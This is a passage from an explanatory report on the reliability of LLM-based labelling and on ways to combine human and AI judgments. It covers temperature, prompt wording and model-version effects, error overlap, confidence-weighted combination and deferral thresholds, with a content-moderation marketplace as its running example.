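Labels were still least stable in one of the three categories, which covered real faults caused by something outside the project, such as a change in someone else's software. All three runs agreed on about 80% of these reports, compared with 92% to 94% in the other categories. The models also mislabelled about half of these reports, compared with 12% and 17% in the other two categories.

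Tichý and colleagues had models label 115 examples of "like" at different temperatures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave identical labels on every run at temperatures of 0 and 0.5, and its kappa between runs was still 0.88 at a temperature of 2. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which reasoned before answering, had a kappa between runs of about 0.77 to 0.80 at temperatures from 0 to 1. At 1.5, its runs failed completely, largely because it could no longer produce answers in the required format.

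Setting the temperature to 0 made one model perfectly repeatable, but another model's labels still varied considerably. DeepSeek's labels became slightly more accurate as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, so the most repeatable setting is not always the most accurate.

### Rounding errors on a busy server

If the software always picks the highest-scoring option, the same model and prompt should give the same label every time. They may not, partly because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice would still give 100. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which it would round to 101.

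Real chips keep more digits, but they add up a great many numbers. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and many programs add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. A listing's scores can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the model then.

These differences matter most when two options are almost tied. They also matter more when a model reasons before choosing a label, because it has to choose each token of the reasoning too, and one changed word early on can lead to a different argument and a different label. This may be why DeepSeek V4 Pro was not fully repeatable at a temperature of 0.

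In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab traced much of this variation to changing batch sizes. They removed it by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size. Customers of a commercial model usually can't make that change themselves.

In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-4o the same request 100 times, asking which of two businesses was more likely to succeed, based on their descriptions. The probability it gave to one business ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. They report that the range persisted at a temperature of 0 and attribute it to hardware and rounding, although they did not test those causes separately.

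Business A was the more probable label all 100 times, so a system that always chose the more probable label would have given the same answer each time. A system that sampled labels according to their probabilities would sometimes have chosen B. If the probability had varied by the same amount around 0.5, the more probable label would have changed too, and so would the first system's answer.

### Rewording the prompt

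A prompt is part of the input, so rewording it changes the numbers that go through the network even if a person would read both versions the same way. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 20 prompts written to mean the same thing. The models classified 500 questions by the kind of answer each called for, such as a number, a place or a person. The temperature was 0, so random sampling should have played no part.

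Depending on the prompt, accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% for GPT-4o mini and from 39% to 76% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. GPT-4o mini's best prompt was an instruction to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer expected. Its worst was a more casual question about what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. Both prompts listed the same six categories. On average, GPT-4o mini gave the same label under two different prompts only about 71% of the time.

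Liu also had the models rate political statements on a six-point scale of truthfulness and concluded that wording matters less when a task relies on factual knowledge. This depends heavily on the scoring. The prompts agreed closely when near misses earned partial credit, but when only identical labels counted, pairs of prompts agreed 46% to 71% of the time and accuracy was about 30%. The agreement scores were close together, as Liu points out, but only because the prompts disagreed to a similar extent. Labels from either task would be unstable for a marketplace that has to act on them.

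Liu tested two small, dated models, and one person wrote all the prompts. Camuffo and colleagues found a similar effect in the larger GPT-4o, though they used only one pair of business descriptions. Rearranging the question's clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Swapping in synonyms shifted them by only 3 points, which could easily have been chance.

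The largest effect, 85 points, came from asking the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of the company's founder. Two people in those roles might well disagree, so that figure is a poor measure of consistency. The answer format is a better example of an arbitrary choice. Asked whether business A was better than business B, GPT-4o mini almost always answered "no" when it had to choose between yes and no, but leaned towards "yes" when it could answer on a scale.

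Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared how the prompt and random sampling affect the labels given to the same texts. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and asked a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it discussed taxes. They made 64 versions of the prompt by switching six components on or off, including the topic definition and the classification rules. To test random sampling, they ran one version ten times at a temperature of 1. Seven open models labelled the texts, and so did the three researchers, working separately.

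| Model | Changed label at least once in ten runs: people agreed / split | Two prompts gave different labels: people agreed / split |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% / 2.0% | 5.8% / 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% / 6.0% | 3.7% / 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% / 1.9% | 5.3% / 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% / 3.3% | 7.2% / 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% / 40.6% | 4.1% / 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% / 15.0% | 18.6% / 17.3% |
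| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% / 30.8% | 8.4% / 18.1% |

The prompt figures come from the seven studies in which the three people agreed best, and the other seven show much the same pattern. The ten-run figures count a text even if its label changed only once, so they overstate how often any two runs would differ. The prompt figures are still higher for five of the seven models, so for those five the choice of prompt clearly mattered more than random sampling. For GPT-OSS and Llama, the two measures are too different to tell which effect was larger.

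In every model except Mistral, the oldest of the seven, the prompt mattered more for texts on which the people disagreed. So much of a model's apparent instability probably comes from texts or rules that could reasonably be read either way. Some of the 64 versions also left out information that a human coder would want, which makes them a harsher test than rewording alone.

Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote one study's instructions with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came to agree with the people almost as well as the people agreed with each other. Two small models did worse, perhaps because the new instructions were longer and more complicated.

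A single rule in a prompt can also make a model miss many cases. When Gupta and colleagues removed a rule about faults in other people's software from their prompt, Gemini 3 Flash caught 62% of the faults with an outside cause, up from 26%. Run-to-run agreement was high, so only repeating the original prompt would have given little reason to suspect the rule.

### Different models, and different versions of one model

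Models trained on different data or by different methods have different weights, so they can score the same item differently. Camuffo and colleagues gave their pair of business descriptions to six models 20 times each. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose business A every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 15% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a later model from the same developer, chose it at least 75% of the time, so switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to this newer model would have reversed the usual answer.

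Since all of this concerns one pair of descriptions, and apparently a difficult one, it doesn't show how many labels would change across a whole collection. The political science texts are a better guide. Nakamura and colleagues ran 13 models on them, including recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their averages imply the following rates of agreement between two randomly chosen models and between two of the three people:

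| | Two models agreed | Two people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies where people agreed best | 88% | 87% |
| The other seven studies | 85% | 75% |

The models therefore agreed with each other about as often as people did on the clearer tasks, and more often on the less clear ones. The comparison may be unfair to people, because the three researchers had no practice round and did not discuss difficult cases, as a trained team normally would. Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

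A marketplace can guard against a supplier's model changes by running an open model on its own computers or by requesting a specific dated version, although suppliers eventually retire old versions. A model that stays the same has an advantage over people in work that lasts several years, because people's habits change.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The sources of variation discussed so far can all cause the same item to be labeled differently each time. A conventional image or text classifier with fixed weights largely avoids these sources, but its accuracy can still vary greatly between kinds of items.

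Training adjusts a classifier's weights to suit the training examples, which doesn't guarantee sensible answers for items that look different. Suppose the marketplace trains a classifier on last year's listings, in which sellers of counterfeit watches usually wrote "replica". This year they write "inspired by" and photograph the watches differently. The classifier may get many of the new listings wrong. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues found that accuracy can fall even when the change is subtle. They collected new photographs by following the procedure behind a standard test set, and a wide range of image classifiers did noticeably worse on them than on the original set.

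LLMs are trained on far more varied text, so they may cope better with unusual material. Tichý and colleagues found that nearly all their models were over 95% accurate at telling apart Middle English nouns whose spellings overlap. In finding the dictionary form of Old English words, the best system reached 98.7%, with the help of a program that checked each answer against a dictionary. Few people can read these old forms of English, but scholars have written a great deal about them, so they may be easier for a model than slang that sellers invented last month.

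### One reader and three models on the same myths

Few studies directly compare how consistently a person and a modern LLM repeat their own classifications. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) does so using English translations of three Sumerian myths. One expert read each myth three times, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max read each one ten times. In each reading, the expert or model divided the myth into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "preparation", "disruption" or "return".

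The expert's labels agreed between readings with a kappa of 0.17 to 0.29, compared with 0.50 to 0.85 for the models. The expert had designed the labelling scheme, so unfamiliar categories can't explain the low agreement. The expert placed the boundaries between segments fairly consistently, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73. In two of the myths, much of the disagreement came from starting the same label one step earlier or later in the story, so the label kappas understate how similar the readings were.

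However, the expert's readings were between five weeks and ten months apart, while the models' runs were almost simultaneous. Shvets recognises that this makes the overall levels hard to compare, but argues that it can't explain why the expert's labels were less stable than the boundaries, since both come from the same readings. The time between readings might still explain it, because a person's idea of what counts as "disruption" could drift over several months while their sense of where a scene ends stays the same.

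The delay would also matter to a buyer of labels, because a person can forget or revise an interpretation between March and October, while a model's fixed weights stay the same. But the study tested only one person on a highly interpretive task, so it can't show how people in general compare with models. The amyloid experts repeated more than 90% of their labels after six months.

The models' consistency may partly come from using a similar template for every story. Shvets tested whether the order of labels in two myths helped predict the order in the third. It helped most for Opus and least for the human expert, who seems to have adapted more to each myth. These myths have no correct labels, so nobody can tell which approach produced the better reading.

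### Stable scores that people disagree with

A model can give stable answers that clearly differ from people's, even when people agree with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small models running on local computers, LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers and agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 between any two people.

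| | LLaMA 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA was the more repeatable of the two, but its scores were further from the human scores. It was far too generous nearly every time, so in the terms used in *Noise*, it had a large bias and very little occasion noise. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.59 for factual questions but only 0.03 for mathematics, so its scores for mathematical answers were almost useless despite being stable.

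These models are much weaker than the best current ones, and scoring answers differs from sorting items into categories. Still, in this study the usual claim is clearly wrong in one sense and right in another. The models were highly consistent with themselves, but the people agreed with each other far more than the models agreed with them.

### Which variation can be switched off

The marketplace can remove most random variation by setting the temperature to 0 and choosing a model that answers without long reasoning. Keeping the same model version and prompt prevents sudden changes caused by switching either one. If small differences still matter, the marketplace can run its own copy of the model with software that always adds numbers in the same order. The simplest solution is to store each listing's label and reuse it whenever the same listing comes back.

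Keeping the prompt fixed hides how much the labels depend on its wording but doesn't reduce that dependence. If an equally sensible wording would have changed 10% of the labels, those labels depend on an arbitrary choice, even if the marketplace makes the same choice every time. It can estimate how many labels are affected by trying several prompts and models on a sample. A majority vote over their answers can help. Where the answers differ because the rules are vague, clarifying the rules should help both the models and the people.

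No setting makes an AI equally accurate on easy and hard items. In the worked case, the AI labels 57% of hard listings correctly. Raising that figure requires a better model, better training data, or another classifier that correctly labels some of the listings the AI gets wrong.

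## Independent errors, shared errors and the most a combination can gain

The cheapest way to add a classifier is to run the same AI again. The marketplace could run its model three times on each listing and take the majority label, but this helps only if the model makes mistakes on different listings each time.

Imagine two AIs that are each right 85% of the time. The steady AI fails on the same 15% of listings on every run. The erratic AI has a 15% chance of error on every listing, and an error on one run has no effect on the next. Voting over three runs leaves the steady AI at 85%, because all three votes are identical. The erratic AI wins the vote if all three runs are right, which has probability $p^3$, or if exactly two are, which has probability $3p^2(1-p)$. Together these come to

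$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

With $p = 0.85$, a majority vote over three runs is correct 93.9% of the time, and a vote over five runs is correct 97.3% of the time. Two runs of the erratic AI give the same label only 74.5% of the time, so it would do far worse than the steady AI on a test of repeatability, but it is still the better one to buy if extra runs are cheap.

Most models probably fall somewhere in between, where instability is a poor guide to how much voting will help. Suppose an AI always gets 70% of listings right, gets another 15% right on four runs out of five, and gets the remaining 15% right on only one run in five. Its accuracy is again 85%, and two runs disagree on 9.6% of listings. A three-run vote raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6% on the listings it usually gets right, and lowers it from 20% to 10.4% on those it usually gets wrong. The two changes cancel, so overall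 accuracy stays at 85%. Voting strengthens the model's existing tendency on each item, so it lowers accuracy on items the model gets right less than half the time.

LLMs used for labelling seem closer to the steady AI. On the software reports Gupta and colleagues used, all three runs matched 89.5% of the time on average, so a vote would have overruled a single run on at most about 3.5% of reports. When GPT-4.1 gave consistent answers to Ding's hard science questions, the majority answer was still wrong nearly half the time. More runs can't fix errors like those; that requires a classifier that fails on different items.

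### What counts as complementarity

A human-AI combination achieves complementarity on a set of items if

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{combined}} > \max(\text{accuracy}_{\text{human}},\ \text{accuracy}_{\text{AI}})$$

In the worked case, the AI classifies 85% of listings correctly and the person 80%. A combination that scored 83% would beat the person but still fail the test, because the marketplace would do better using the AI alone.

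How much room there is above 85% depends on who is wrong about what. Multiplying the accuracies within each group of listings gives these expected numbers per hour:

| | Easy listings | Hard listings | All listings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 607.2 | 79.8 | 687 | 68.7% |
| Only the AI right | 128.8 | 34.2 | 163 | 16.3% |
| Only the person right | 52.8 | 60.2 | 113 | 11.3% |
| Both wrong | 11.2 | 25.8 | 37 | 3.7% |

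A rule that picks one of the two labels must fail on the 3.7% of listings where both are wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 96.3%. It would reach that limit only if it picked the correct label in all 276 disagreements. Tossing a coin over each disagreement gives 82.5% accuracy, which is worse than using the AI alone. A rule that is equally good at spotting the person's errors and the AI's has to pick correctly in more than 59% of disagreements to beat the AI, and picking correctly in 75% gives 89.4% accuracy.

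Trusting the AI on every easy listing and the person on every hard one gives 87.6%, less than a quarter of the way from 85% to the cap. Getting closer requires knowing more about each listing than whether it is hard, such as how sure the person and the AI are, or getting another opinion. The hybrid confirmation tree gets another opinion by calling in a second person.

The cap depends on error overlap, which is how often the person and the AI are both wrong about the same listing. If their errors were independent across the whole collection, both would be wrong on 3% of listings. The actual overlap is 3.7% because both make more errors on hard listings. With the same two accuracies, the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 15%. At 15%, the person would be wrong on every listing the AI gets wrong, so no way of choosing between their labels could improve on the AI.

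Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, state exactly what a combination has to do, using the name "synergy" for complementarity. They record whether the person, the AI and the final label were right, in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. So 101 means that the person was right, the AI was wrong and the final label was right. If the final label never departs from one that both gave, synergy requires that

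$$\Pr(101) > \Pr(010) \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(011) > \Pr(100)$$

The left-hand condition says that siding with the person against the AI must rescue more items than it spoils. The right-hand condition says the same about siding with the AI. The final label may also overturn one on which the person and the AI agreed. Let $D = \Pr(110) - \Pr(001)$ be the net damage from this, meaning the share of items that overturning an agreed label spoils, minus the share that it rescues. Synergy then holds if and only if

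$$\Pr(101) - \Pr(010) > D \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(011) - \Pr(100) > D$$

None of this adds much to the definition, since subtracting the AI's accuracy from the final accuracy gives the left-hand condition. It is useful in practice because a project can count each of the four kinds of disagreement and see which one is preventing the gain.

### Do people and AI fail on the same items?

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that people's and machines' errors overlapped little enough for a combination to gain a lot. The study compared three sets of crowdsourced labels with 13 machine classifiers on small photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats, ships and trucks. The people were about 82% accurate and the machines 84.5% to 90%. But people did better on the images where the machines had low confidence, because the machines'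 accuracy fell sharply with their confidence while people's accuracy hardly changed.

Pairing a machine that was 84.96% accurate with a person who was 81.88% accurate capped their combined accuracy at 95.82%. Pairing the same machine with a second machine that was 89.95% accurate gave a cap of only 92.34%. The person raised the cap more, despite being less accurate, because the person's mistakes differed more from the first machine's. The caps imply that the machine and the person were both wrong on 4.2% of images, compared with 2.7% if their errors had been independent. They also imply that the two machines were both wrong on 7.7% of images, about five times the 1.5% expected from independent errors. Machines remained similar to each other even when Liu and colleagues trained them on different people's labels or used different network designs.

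A simple rule that took the person's label whenever the machine's confidence was low added 5.09 percentage points, a little under half of the gain possible under the cap. This result may overstate the benefit of the approach, because the machines had learned from the crowd workers' error-filled labels. Models trained on clean labels can score extremely well on these photographs, which would leave people far fewer errors to correct.

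The seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed give a broader picture. Doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. From the published counts it is possible to work out how often both initial diagnoses were wrong, and how often they would have been if the errors were independent:

| Task | Doctors right | AI right | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Final decision right |
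|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 20.1% | 12.2% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 10.3% | 4.3% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 13.0% | 6.3% | 80% |

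In all seven studies, people and AI were wrong together more often than independent errors would predict, though the difference was trivial for the spinal X-rays. Five of the studies used simulated AI advice, so their overlap partly reflects how the researchers designed the simulation. The other two used real systems, one for spinal X-rays and one for colorectal lesions. The X-ray study had only 288 decisions, so the colorectal study, with more than 10,000, is the best evidence in the table. Its doctors and AI were wrong together about twice as often as independent errors would predict. Choosing perfectly between their initial diagnoses would still have given 87% accuracy, well above that of either alone.

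Synergy appeared in three studies, on spinal X-rays, colitis and colorectal lesions. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the accuracy of the final decisions was between the two. In those four studies, doctors who were right when the AI was wrong kept their diagnosis 85% to 91% of the time, but doctors who were wrong when the AI was right switched to its diagnosis only 16% to 41% of the time. The doctors lost the most accuracy by keeping their own wrong diagnoses. These counts, reported by Campagner and colleagues, give little support to their explanation that the doctors fell into a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

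Evidence on newer models is more limited and less encouraging, and it comes from forecasting rather than classification. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.22 for predictions of effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments, and 0.96 for ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events.

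The larger number probably overstates how similarly people and models think, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. That kind of shared error doesn't arise when judging whether a listing breaks a written rule. The human forecasts also had a mean squared error of 0.51 before adjustment. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25, so something about the raw forecasts or their scaling looks odd.

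Telling the model to be contrarian reduced the correlation from 0.96 to 0.50 on ForecastBench and from 0.22 to −0.34 on the survey experiments. The survey experiments result was the only one among the 12 combinations of prompt and task in which the errors became negatively correlated. The contrarian forecasts of the survey experiments were also less accurate on their own, although they combined slightly better with the human forecasts. So a prompt can make errors more independent, but not reliably. The evidence suggests that people and AI still fail on partly different items, although they share more failures than independence would predict.

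### Combining labels by confidence

To choose well in a disagreement, a system needs to know how much each label is worth. One method, from Kerrigan and colleagues, needs only the AI's probability for each label and a record of the person's past mistakes. As Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, the probability that the correct label is $y$, given that the person chose $h$, is

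$$P(y \mid h, \text{AI}) = \frac{c_{y,h}\, f_y}{\sum_{k} c_{k,h}\, f_k}$$

Here $f_y$ is the AI's probability for label $y$, and $c_{y,h}$ is how often the person answers $h$ when the correct label is $y$. The table of all the $c$ values is the person's confusion matrix.

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of prohibited listings and wrongly prohibits 10% of permitted ones. The AI gives a listing a 30% chance of being prohibited, and the reviewer prohibits it. The formula gives

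$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = 0.77$$

so the combined label is "prohibited". If the AI had given the listing only a 5% chance, the result would have been 30%, and the AI's label would have stood. This reviewer's "prohibited" wins unless the AI is at least 89% sure that the listing is fine. The reviewer's "allowed" is weaker evidence, because this reviewer misses a fifth of prohibited listings, and it loses once the AI is more than 82% sure of a violation.

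The method depends on calibration, which is how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated AI is right about 95% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%. Suppose an overconfident AI labels a listing "allowed" with 95% confidence but is right about only 80% of such listings, and the reviewer labels the listing "prohibited". With the AI's stated confidence, the formula gives a 30% chance of a violation, so the AI's label overrides the reviewer's and the listing goes through. With the true rate, the formula gives a 67% chance and the listing is blocked.

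The formula also assumes that, among listings with the same correct label, the AI's probabilities don't help predict which label the person will choose. This assumption lets the marketplace estimate the AI's probabilities on one set of listings and the person's confusion matrix on another, but it also means the method never measures how much the AI's and the person's errors overlap.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues removed that assumption in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). Yáñez, Luo and colleagues restate the model in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024). In the model, each classifier has an underlying score for each possible label, which tends to be higher for the correct one. The person's scores and the machine's can be correlated, and the model estimates the strength of that correlation from past data.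 It treats the person's chosen label and confidence rating as rough readings of scores that can't be observed directly. It then infers the most likely correct label from these readings and the machine's probabilities.

A simplified version shows how the accuracy gap and the correlation interact. Take two equally common labels and normally distributed scores. Turn each classifier's accuracy into a strength $z$, the point below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. This gives $z_A = 1.04$ for an AI that is 85% accurate and $z_H = 0.84$ for a person who is 80% accurate. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the best possible combination has strength

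$$z^2 = z_A^2 + \frac{(z_H - \rho z_A)^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

The fraction is what the person adds, and for these two accuracies it works out as follows:

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of the best combination |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 94.4% |
| 0 | 90.9% |
| 0.3 | 88.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.5% |
| 0.8 | 85.0% |

The person adds nothing when $\rho = z_H / z_A$, which is 0.81 here. Above that, the formula can gain only by counting the person's opinion as evidence for the opposite answer, which no marketplace should rely on. If the person were only 60% accurate, the limit would fall to 0.24. A weaker partner can still help, but the weaker it is, the more independent its errors must be. These figures assume that both sides report their confidence perfectly, so real systems will probably gain less.

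Fitting the full Bayesian model is slow, and Yáñez and colleagues proposed a simpler method. Each classifier contributes its confidence, with a plus sign if it chose one option and a minus sign if it chose the other. Logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, then finds a weight for each:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_H x_H + \beta_M x_M$$

If the weights are 0.01 for a reviewer and 0.02 for the AI, with $\beta_0 = 0$, a reviewer who is 90 out of 100 confident in "prohibited" contributes +0.9, and an AI that is 30 out of 100 confident in "allowed" contributes −0.6. The total is 0.3, which corresponds to a 57% chance that the listing is prohibited. Because the regression fits all the weights together on the same items, it can give less weight to a classifier that mostly repeats another's evidence. A third or fourth classifier can be included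 by adding a term for each.

Yáñez and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts, each containing a genuine abstract and a version with altered results. They used 503 judgements from 171 experts and three sizes of the model Llama 2. They measured each model's confidence by how much higher a probability it assigned to one version than to the other. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, and adding a person improved all seven possible teams of one or more models. The regression was a little more accurate than the Bayesian model and took seconds to compute rather than 12 to 13 days.

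The researchers chose both the test items and the models to keep the accuracy gap small, because a team might gain nothing from combining judgments if one member were far more accurate than the others. Llama 2 is also long out of date. The result shows that a somewhat less accurate person can improve a team of machines, but it gives no reason to expect the same with a current frontier model on this task.

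### Counting the same evidence twice

In the confusion-matrix example, the reviewer's label raised the probability of a violation from 30% to 77%. Suppose the 30% was already exactly right given everything in the listing, and the reviewer looked at the same photographs and text. The reviewer has no new information, so the probability should stay at 30%. Because the formula treats the reviewer's opinion as separate evidence, it still raises the probability to 77% and blocks the listing.

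Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the AI gives the true probabilities. The confusion-matrix method distorts those probabilities whenever the person's labels carry any information. They then looked for the effect in ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs with 28,997 classifications by 145 people. They adjusted an older image classifier's confidence to create versions ranging from badly to well calibrated, and combined each version with a human label. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combination, whether judged by accuracy or by either of two measures of the quality of the combined probabilities.

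A further experiment used images of skin lesions and simulated people, so the researchers could control what each side saw. When the simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position, the best-calibrated image classifier gave the best combination, but when the simulated person was a copy of the same classifier, the worst-calibrated version gave the most accurate combination. Calibration is therefore most dependable as a goal when the two sides have different information. When they have the same information, the marketplace should test the combined labels directly, since better calibration of the AI may make the combination worse.

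People make the same mistake when they combine opinions in their heads. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call it correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if both always flag the same patients, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. The same would apply to a rare violation on the marketplace, where two flags might justify removing a listing or might mean very little, depending on how independent the errors are.

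Amin and colleagues work out the cost for numerical estimates. Let $\tau_0$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ be the precision of the background knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence, where higher precision means less error. Let $T$ be the sum of the three, and let $\lambda$ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Someone who treats the AI as fully independent then has an expected squared error of

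$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T}\right)$$

If the sources were independent, the error would be $1/T$. The fraction inside the brackets is the proportion by which overlap increases that error. Suppose that $\lambda = 0.6$ and that the background knowledge is as precise as the person's evidence. An AI with less than 40% of the person's precision increases the person's error. Between 40% and about 121%, the person with the AI does better than either alone. Above that, the AI does better alone. With overlap above 75%, the middle range disappears, and the best choice changes directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

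Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse by seeing the AI's estimate. All of the harm comes from misusing the estimate, so a system can avoid much of it by having the person and the AI label separately and combining their labels with a fitted rule. However, the model assumes that people ignore the overlap completely. The doctors in the clinical studies often gave the AI too little weight, which is a different error with different effects.

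Fitting such a rule takes items with known correct labels, and these may be scarce when a model or a task is new. Byun and Wilder ask what a person can safely gain without knowing how good the AI is. Suppose the person is sure of only two limits. The AI's forecasts have a covariance with the truth of at least $\delta$, and the AI's errors have a covariance with the person's own errors of at most $\gamma$. (Covariance measures how far two quantities move together, in their original units.) If $s$ is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is just error, then some use of the AI is certain to improve on the person alone exactly when

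$$\gamma < \delta s$$

If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive $\delta$ is enough. If they are positively correlated, the AI must be better or the person worse. For example, with $\delta = 0.5$ and $s = 0.4$, the error covariance has to stay below 0.2. An expert who makes few errors has a small $s$, so the limit on the covariance is very low.

The condition guarantees only that the combination beats the person, so it is weaker than complementarity, which requires beating the AI as well. Even so, the gains in the forecasting data were small. The safe rule made no difference on ForecastBench with the ordinary prompt. On the survey experiments, it reduced the adjusted human error by about 3%, or 6% with the contrarian prompt.

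### Is complementarity the right target?

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* sets out four objections to judging a system by whether it achieves complementarity:

- The idea has little theory behind it to explain how people and AI should reconcile their answers.
- Checking it requires the correct labels, so it can't help anyone decide about the listing in front of them.
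- It compares accuracies and ignores everything else. A person who is right 40% of the time and an AI that is right 45% of the time achieve complementarity by reaching 50%. A system can also pass overall while doing worse on one group of people or items.
- It treats all gains alike, whatever their size and whatever they cost to obtain.

The paper responds by treating complementarity as only one kind of evidence that the combined process is reliable. A record of outperforming both the human and the AI alone should be weighed with other evidence, such as how the system performs on different groups and after updates. Complementarity is not necessary for reliability, because nothing can outperform an AI that never errs, even though accepting all its labels would be perfectly reliable. It is not sufficient either, as the pair at 50% shows. It is the strongest evidence when the gain is large, lasts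 and doesn't depend on exhausting the people involved.

This rightly accepts most of the objections. Work on error correlation and correction has since partly answered the complaint about theory, but the complaint about cost stands. In the worked case, a rule that settles three quarters of disagreements correctly raises accuracy from 85% to 89.4%, or 44 more correct labels an hour. People have to label all 1,000 listings to find the disagreements, which takes more than 33 hours of work for every hour of listings. Each hour of a reviewer's time therefore yields about 1.3 extra correct labels. Whether that is worth paying for depends on what a wrong label costs, which complementarity doesn't measure.

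## Sending only the uncertain items to a person

Having people label all 1,000 listings wastes most of their time, because the AI is right about 850 of them. Deferral saves much of that time. The AI gives every listing a label and a confidence score, and the marketplace sets a confidence threshold, such as 75%. The AI's label is final if its confidence reaches the threshold; otherwise, a person labels the listing and the marketplace ignores the AI's label.

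*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine people and machines, calls this approach "Learn to Abstain". A separate step decides whether the person or the machine labels each item. Under human oversight, by contrast, the machine labels every item and a person accepts or rejects each label.

### When deferring is worth the cost

Let $a$ be the probability that the AI labels a particular listing correctly, and $h$ the probability that a person would. A wrong label costs $L$ and the person's time costs $c$. Leaving the listing to the AI has an expected loss of $L(1-a)$, and deferring it has an expected loss of $L(1-h) + c$. The marketplace should therefore defer when

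$$L(1-a) > L(1-h) + c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad a < h - \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose reviewers earn $18 an hour, so a two-minute review costs 60 cents. On a hard listing in the worked case, the AI is wrong 43% of the time and the person 30%, so deferring to the person prevents 0.13 errors on average. The review saves money only if a wrong label costs more than about $4.62. On an easy listing, the person is wrong more often than the AI, so deferring would increase errors as well as review costs.

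If the person is always right, $h$ is 1 and the rule depends only on the AI's confidence. It is then close to a rule that *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces to Chow's 1970 work on machines that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for an error and $c$ for declining, the machine should answer only if it is at least $1-c$ confident.

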